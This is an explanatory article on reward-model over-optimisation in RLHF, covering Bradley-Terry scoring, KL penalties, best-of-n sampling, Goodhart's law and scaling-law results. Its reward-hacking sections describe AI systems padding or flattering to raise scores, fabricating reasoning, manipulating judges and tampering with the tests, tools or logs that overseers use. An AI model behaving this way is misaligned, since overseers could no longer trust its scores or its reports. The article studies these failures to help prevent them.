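# Reward-model over-optimisation and AI that follows predicted human judgements

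## How human judgements become a training signal

Reward-model over-optimisation is a failure in training AI systems. Developers want an AI assistant to give answers that people would approve of, but nobody can read and mark every answer it produces during training. So developers build a second system, a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how people would judge it, and they train the assistant to raise that score. At first the answers improve along with the score. If the training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse in people's judgement.

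Paul Christiano's "pseudo-genie", a proposal from his 2015 debate with fellow AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also relies on predictions of human judgement. It is an AI that obeys the instruction it expects a person would give, usually without asking first. Both arrangements use a prediction in place of a human judgement. Whether that is safe depends on how people build the prediction and what they then do with it.

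### Why a program cannot mark most answers

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. On a web page, for example, the text after a question may well be another question. Developers therefore train the model further, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

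For some tasks, a short program can judge the answer. *Lecture 5*, from an online course on these methods, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where the program checks whether the answer is 77. Its contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, so a marker has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and has fewer loopholes to exploit. It also says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, yet open-ended requests are common. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that free writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in their data, while classification and question answering,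 the tasks best suited to automatic metrics, made up about 18% of what customers used the models for.

People have still tried to write rules for open-ended tasks. For summaries, the usual rule was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a human. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which ROUGE tracked human opinion poorly, and reports that people preferred summaries from a system that optimised a learned score to summaries from one that optimised ROUGE. Physical tasks have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where it is hard to write a formula for success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A simple formula will capture the intention roughly, and a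 robot that maximises it may satisfy the formula without producing the egg people wanted.

### From comparisons to a score

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define or demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to learn a reward function. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. They fitted the reward function to these answers and trained the learning system against it, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions in general, producing the InstructGPT models.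 The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write good answers to prompts. They then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches a model to answer, but Stiennon and colleagues note that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

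Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded from six pairwise comparisons, for four answers, to 36, for nine.

To turn the pairs into a score, the researchers took the model that had learned from demonstrations, removed the final layer (the part that picks the next token) and trained what remained to output a single number r for any prompt and answer. They interpreted that number through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from paired contests. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

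P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. Then d = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The predicted share is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

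Fitting the model means adjusting it to give the labellers' actual choices the highest possible probability. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If labellers split 73 to 27 in favour of A over many such comparisons, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average penalty.

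Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. A letter without a spelling mistake will score well above the same letter with one, because nearly everybody will prefer it. But experts may split almost evenly over two medical recommendations, and the gap will then be small even if one of them is dangerous.

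### Training against the score

The last step uses only prompts, with no human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. The model being trained is called the policy, and one can think of it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

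No person takes part in this loop because human labelling would cost too much. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its openly released models, describes a main training stage in which every update used 256 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 4,096 responses. Human labellers could not keep up with that volume.

Left alone, the loop would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this step began. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the standard objective is to maximise

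average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from π. The first term is the average score that the policy's responses earn. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), that is, of how many times more probable the response has become. Its unit is the nat. If training has changed nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the policy now confines itself to a class of answers that the reference policy gave one time in ten, keeping their relative frequencies, each has become ten times more probable and the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. For a class that used to turn up one time in a thousand it is 6.9.

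Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, when they might otherwise collapse into a single type. It also keeps them close to the kind of answer the reward model was trained on, where there is some evidence for its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues added another term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on several standard language tests.

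β determines how strongly the policy favours higher-scoring responses. For a single prompt, the best policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses were equally likely originally and their scores differ by 1, then at β = 1 the policy favours the higher-scoring one 73% to 27%, the same proportion in which people are predicted to prefer it. At β = 0.1, it favours that response by about 22,000 to one. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference among labellers into a near-certainty in the policy, and if the reward model has that preference wrong, the policy will almost always be wrong too.

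A simpler method, best-of-n, needs no further training. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as n grows the result depends more on the reward model. Best-of-n can also supply training data. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode with technical notes, Meta's 2024 recipe for Llama 3 sampled several answers to each prompt, filtered them with a reward model and trained the model on those that passed, over six rounds. Meta did not run reinforcement learning against the reward model's score.

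The method spread because of its results. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers now centre their training recipes on large-scale training with problems that a program can mark. On the Interconnects podcast, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that developers still use reward models but no longer make them the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that models that learn to reason this way still go through large amounts of RLHF.

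Nvidia used both kinds of reward to train Nemotron 3 Super. One stage used 21 training environments with verifiable rewards, alongside a reward model fitted to human preferences that ran throughout the stage. A separate final stage used RLHF alone. Finbarr Timbers, Lambert's guest on the podcast, described the gains from that final stage as "pretty massive" and suspected that other developers had dropped it partly to follow fashion, without rigorously testing what it contributed.

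Many reward models are now "generative", meaning that a language model reasons about an answer in words before scoring it. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) reports growing use of them. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads the conversation and two candidate answers, works through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them. It was still trained on human preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese open model trained with a combination of fixed rules and two kinds of learned scorer. The conventional kind is efficient and consistent but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns. The generative kind resists this better but gives noisier scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models altogether with a model that judges answers using written rubrics and needs few human annotations.

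All of this comes from developers who publish their training recipes. The makers of the strongest closed models have not made public how much they rely on learned rewards.

### The prediction gap and the judgement gap

The phrase "training on human preferences" can conflate three things: what a user wants, the judgement a labeller gives, and the judgement a reward model predicts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a long contract, wanting to know what signing it would commit them to. One candidate summary reads smoothly but omits a penalty for early termination; another is clumsy but complete. A labeller who has a few minutes, and no reason to look for that clause, picks the smooth one. The reward model's score for each summary is a prediction of the labeller's judgement, which it may or may not match.

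The difference between the predicted judgement and the one a person would actually give can be called the prediction gap. It can be small on material similar to the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But these figures apply to the kind of answers the labellers had been comparing. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that optimisation changes which answers the policy gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. A gap measured before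 policy training may therefore be a poor guide to the gap at the end.

The judgement gap is the difference between the judgement a person gives and what that person wants. RLHF widens this gap because the person judging a response is usually not the person it is meant to help. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess from the text what the user intended. Instructions to labellers can widen the gap too. The same team asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers "really care about". In an earlier summarisation project, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions and regular feedback, and their labellers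 came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This agreement does not establish that either group judged a summary as someone relying on it would.

Reducing one gap can leave the other unchanged. More comparisons and a larger reward model may shrink the prediction gap, but a perfect predictor of the labeller in the contract example would still score the smooth summary higher. More careful labelling would help in that case, but not when an answer is so unusual that the reward model scores it wrongly. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether the high score comes from the reward model's error or the labeller's.

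## What over-optimisation is and what it is not

Suppose a developer optimises a policy against a reward model and tracks two averages along the way. The proxy reward is the average score from that reward model. The gold reward is the average by the standard that the score should predict. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns this into a test on successive versions of a policy. Writing Ĵ for the average proxy reward and J for the average gold reward, over-optimisation occurs between step t and step t + 1 if

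Ĵ(t + 1) > Ĵ(t) and J(t + 1) < J(t).

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score rises while the gold reward falls. If both fall, the training run has failed in some ordinary way, and the developer can see the failure in the reward model's scores. During over-optimisation, those scores suggest progress. In best-of-n sampling, increasing n takes the place of further training steps. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which gold reward declines the hacking threshold.

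An over-optimised policy may still be better than the one the developer started with. If gold reward rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.6, the fall is over-optimisation, but training has still improved the policy overall. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use a different criterion in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They start from a proxy that correlates with the gold reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and call it hackable only if the policy that maximises it gets less gold reward than the reference policy.

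The definition also depends on which gold standard a researcher uses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard, so any decline they saw came from smaller models failing to predict the larger one. They point out that the judgement gap is another source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. A policy can therefore look fine when measured against labellers' judgements but be well past its peak when measured against what users want.

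### Overfitting, miscalibration and reward hacking

The problem most similar to over-optimisation is overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the same problem, with performance on a finite sample as the proxy. Developers can catch overfitting by testing the reward model on human comparisons held back from training. That test does not catch over-optimisation, because the optimised policy may write a different kind of answer from those in the comparisons.

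Miscalibration means that the scores themselves are wrong. For example, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus 5 gets every score wrong by the same amount. Best-of-n still picks the answer with the highest gold reward, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change the order. The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either. Under the e^(r/β) rule for that policy, the extra 5 multiplies every response's weight by e^(5/β), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes this factor. Wahi uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to any decline.

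Scaling up the scores is nearly as harmless. If the proxy is twice the gold reward, best-of-n makes the same choices, and KL-penalised training behaves as if β were half as large. The policy then moves further from its starting point, but towards answers with higher gold reward.

More worryingly, a reward model can be accurate on almost everything and still be over-optimised. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the gold reward except among the highest-scoring few per cent, where they made the gold reward fall as the proxy rose. If the faulty region is the top 5%, a single random response has a 5% chance of falling in it. But best-of-50 returns a response from that region whenever at least one of the 50 falls in it, which happens 92% of the time. In their experiment, the gold reward rose and then fell as the number of responses sampled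 increased.

For the same reason, the gap between average proxy reward and average gold reward does not measure harm. In the example with the constant of 5, the gap is 5 even though nothing is wrong. Wahi suggests subtracting the reference policy's gap, to separate miscalibration from what optimisation added, but still recommends reporting both rewards. The gap can grow even while the policy steadily improves, as the Gaussian example below shows.

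Reward hacking is a much wider term. Many researchers, including Khalaf and colleagues, use it for the rise and fall described here, but it also covers any behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track. No reward model was involved; a person had simply chosen the wrong thing to count. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sorts such behaviour into four levels:

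- exploiting surface features, such as length or flattery;
- taking shortcuts, such as fabricating the reasoning behind a correct final answer;
- manipulating the judge;
- tampering with the tests, tools or logs through which people oversee the system.

Reward hacking does not require a decline either. Wahi reports that a change to one system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had acquired vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that stayed the same. This is reward hacking because the score rose for a bad reason, but it is not over-optimisation by the test above.

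### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The law is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms. Answer length illustrates all four, and Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate two.

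Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever we select on a measure that correlates imperfectly with what we want. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, with plenty of exceptions. The longest of a hundred answers will probably be better than average, but not by as much as its length suggests, because selecting for length also favours answers that are long for no good reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which summarises the taxonomy, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this kind of Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount it accordingly.

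In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation held. For example, labellers might compare answers of 50 to 300 words, a range in which the longer answer is usually better. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes 2,000 words, where extra length no longer helps and may well annoy the reader. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

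Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers are longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. How much this matters depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n chooses among answers the model would have written anyway, and the longer ones still tend to be more informative. Training, however, can increase length directly by making padding more common.

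Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that games the measure, according to the summary of the taxonomy in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The agent might be the policy itself, if it has worked out how the scorer treats length and pads its answers to exploit that. Ordinary training can produce padding without any such insight, by reinforcing whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their findings might not hold for models capable of them.

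### Why independent Gaussian noise cannot cause a decline

The regressional case has an exact solution when gold reward and noise are both Gaussian (bell-curve shaped). Suppose gold reward has mean 0 and variance 1 across the reference policy's answers, and the proxy is gold reward plus independent noise with the same distribution. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold reward of 2, because gold reward and noise each contribute half of the score on average.

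In general, with both means at zero,

expected gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

A proxy score of 4 predicts a gold reward of 1 if the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, and 3.2 if the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance. The predicted gold reward is always a positive fraction of the proxy score, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold reward.

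When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, best-of-10 sampling yields an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average gold reward of 1.09. Best-of-100 yields 3.55 and 1.77, and best-of-1,000 yields 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between proxy score and gold reward more than doubles from n = 10 to n = 1,000. Selecting on the gold reward itself would have yielded 3.24 at n = 1,000, so the noise reduces the gain from selection, but it never makes further optimisation harmful. Gold reward did eventually fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so they conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or another Goodhart effect was at work. They mostly blame extremal Goodhart.

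In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the gold reward. They keep both Gaussian but let them be correlated, with the gold reward varying more than the error. Gold reward still grows without limit as the proxy does. They call this outcome benign because gold reward keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy fades among the highest-scoring answers.

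Their condition on the variances matters here. Suppose the error has four times the variance of the gold reward and tends strongly to be larger on worse answers, with a covariance of −1.5. Each extra point of proxy score then predicts a quarter of a point less gold reward. Because the relationship is still a straight line, the answers get worse from the first step of optimisation. Gaussian errors therefore cannot produce the treacherous pattern in which optimisation helps for a while and then hurts. The reward model in this example would also disagree with people on more than half of ordinary comparisons, and its developers would presumably notice.

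### Errors that can cause a decline

Over-optimisation can be caused by errors outside the training data, as the 2,000-word answer shows, or by features that the reward model leaves out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about trade-offs, optimising a proxy that ignores some of what people value can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Suppose a reward model counts the points an answer covers but ignores their accuracy, and answers are limited to 300 words. At first the policy makes room for more points by cutting padding. Once the padding is gone, it can add points only by cutting the qualifications that made the others true.

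Leaving something out is not always harmful, though. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it gives 1 to cleaning the attic alone and 0 to cleaning the other two rooms, although the second plan is worth twice as much to the owner. In this example, the omission is safe as long as the neglected rooms together are worth no more than the least valuable room that the proxy counts.

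Heavy-tailed errors are a separate danger because they defeat the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns, which include occasional enormous moves, are heavy-tailed, unlike people's heights. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

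When the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, a new policy can raise its average proxy reward with only a small KL penalty by very rarely producing responses with extremely high scores and otherwise behaving as before. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. If the new policy produces such responses 1% of the time, its average proxy reward rises by more than 10 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is the same and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the first of these policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the gold reward hardly changes in either case.

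Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although strictly the result is a failure to improve. They obtain a similar result when keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is much lighter-tailed, the average gold reward rises and then falls back to its starting level as the threshold increases. It never drops below that level, because good responses are always somewhat more likely to exceed the threshold. This pattern counts as over-optimisation on Wahi's test but not as hacking on Laidlaw's.

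When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit. To find out whether errors in real reward models are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores on tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched directly for strings of tokens with very high scores. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised average reward by roughly 0.02. A wider search might still find more extreme strings, and light-tailed scores do not prove light-tailed errors, but the evidence suggests that heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

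Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence instead: errors may be largest on particular kinds of answer. One of their examples shows how little this takes. Gold reward follows a standard bell curve. Answers within one unit of average quality carry a random error with a variance of 4, and all others carry none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is not biased towards anything. Yet among answers scoring above 1 the average gold reward is 0.74, and among those scoring above 4 it is 0.32. Mediocre answers with lucky errors have crowded out the good ones. (At far higher scores the average creeps up again, but only towards 1.)

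El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large errors occur mainly on bad answers, and pushing up the proxy drives gold reward to its minimum. Yet gold reward collapses faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail is not a sufficient guide if the errors depend on quality.

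In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can rise much more than KL when a policy makes a rare response vastly more common. At order 2, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a Rényi divergence of 18.4 nats. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, capping Rényi divergence also caps how far the proxy reward can inflate. This closes the loophole Kwa and colleagues found, but it does not make the reward model's errors independent of quality.

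### The shapes a curve can take

As n grows, best-of-n chooses responses ever closer to the top of the proxy ranking, so its effect on gold reward depends on how gold reward varies with proxy rank. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves: gold reward improves throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or declines throughout. They say these are the only possibilities for any bounded gold reward, given mild conditions that best-of-n meets.

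The list is complete only if gold reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. The table compares a case that meets this condition with one that does not.

| n | Average gold reward if gold = u − 0.9u¹⁰ | Average gold reward if gold = u − 0.9u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.02 |

In the middle column, gold reward increases with rank up to about the 78th percentile and then decreases, so best-of-n also improves and then gets worse as n grows. The extra term on the right matters only for the top few per cent of responses, which it makes excellent, so quality rises, falls and rises again. A developer who stopped testing at n = 20 would see the same kind of curve in both cases and could not tell them apart.

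Researchers report the rise and fall more often than any other shape. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for instance, reports that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. But an imperfect proxy does not guarantee this pattern, and the position of the peak depends on where the proxy's errors are.

### How good a proxy would have to be

Skalse and colleagues define what would make a proxy safe however hard anyone optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same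 value.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with gold rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and the reward model gives them 10, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that chooses between the best and worst answers by tossing a coin has an average proxy reward of 5 and an average gold reward of 5. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a lower proxy reward, 1, but a higher gold reward, 9. For a single prompt, the only non-trivial proxies that avoid this problem are positive multiples of the gold reward, with or without a constant added. The miscalibrated proxy from earlier, with its extra 5, therefore meets the strictest standard, which is to rank all policies correctly.

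Restricting the policies to a finite list helps prevent reward hacking, as with the robot that may clean any combination of three rooms, but considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness does not. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

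Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is an elaborate behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training would be unlikely to find. The three-answer example has a similar weakness. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often, both best-of-n and KL-penalised training will shift it steadily towards the best one, raising the gold reward throughout. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the route that training takes, because in practice that route is erratic and poorly understood. Their definition therefore requires an unhackable proxy to be safe on every route, though a hackable one may still be safe on the route that training actually follows.

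## How far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls

To find where gold reward peaks, researchers must measure it repeatedly during optimisation. If people supply the gold standard, this takes a very large number of comparisons, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human labellers, and most later measurements follow their design.

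### A reward model in the labellers' place

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as its gold standard. For each prompt, a policy wrote two answers, the gold model scored both, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data showed which answer was preferred but not the scores. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

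One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores vary erratically on any single question, but their average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls as more answers are sampled.

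### Formulas for the rise and fall

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gain in gold reward over the reference policy closely followed

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are constants that differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward climbs and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The researchers attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart.

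The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147. Stopping a little before or after the peak loses little of the gain. Best-of-10 achieves 83% of the maximum and best-of-1,000 achieves 95%, but by n = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 66%. The formula gives zero gain at 16 nats, though reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

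For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b − b·ln d. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a divergence of 7.4 nats and a gain of 1.36. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to b. If b drops by a fifth, to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain there rises to 1.79.

The researchers found these formulas by trying various shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, without deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Neither formula has a lower limit, so both eventually give losses larger than any real scoring system could register. However, the best-of-n formula correctly predicted measurements beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and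 only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models can be optimised further before quality falls. As the proxy grew, *b* fell smoothly under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by reducing the downward effect that *b* measures, as in the example where *b* drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

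More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for the shortage. The penalty used to fit reward models is 0.693 for random guessing, and lower is better. It was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 with 8,000 different comparisons.

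Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. They had expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but they caution that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

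Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did see larger policies peak sooner. They trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with language models judging pairs of stories. Some judges reasoned in words before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. With a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, although the largest policy also reached the highest peak. With a verdict-only judge, the larger policies did better. The two studies don't directly conflict, because the other study located the peak by divergence and this one by training step, and a large policy might diverge more in each step.

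Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its value in training. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out comparisons at every size, but in seven of eight matched pairs, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher gold peak. In another experiment, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A developer who picks a reward model by its test accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one. The experiments do not show that reasoning caused the lower peaks, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

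Comparing optimisation methods by KL divergence does not show which is safer. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same deterioration. Best-of-n only picks among answers that the reference policy already gives, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence has nothing to do with quality. If a policy used British spelling in one answer in a hundred and training made it always do so, the divergence would be 4.6 nats, more than the divergence at the peak in the best-of-n example. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher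 peak.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some popular training methods skip the reward model. They invert the e^(r/β) rule for KL-penalised training, so that any policy implies a reward for each response. This reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability, plus a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the human comparisons. One might hope that this avoids over-optimisation, since there is no separate proxy to exploit.

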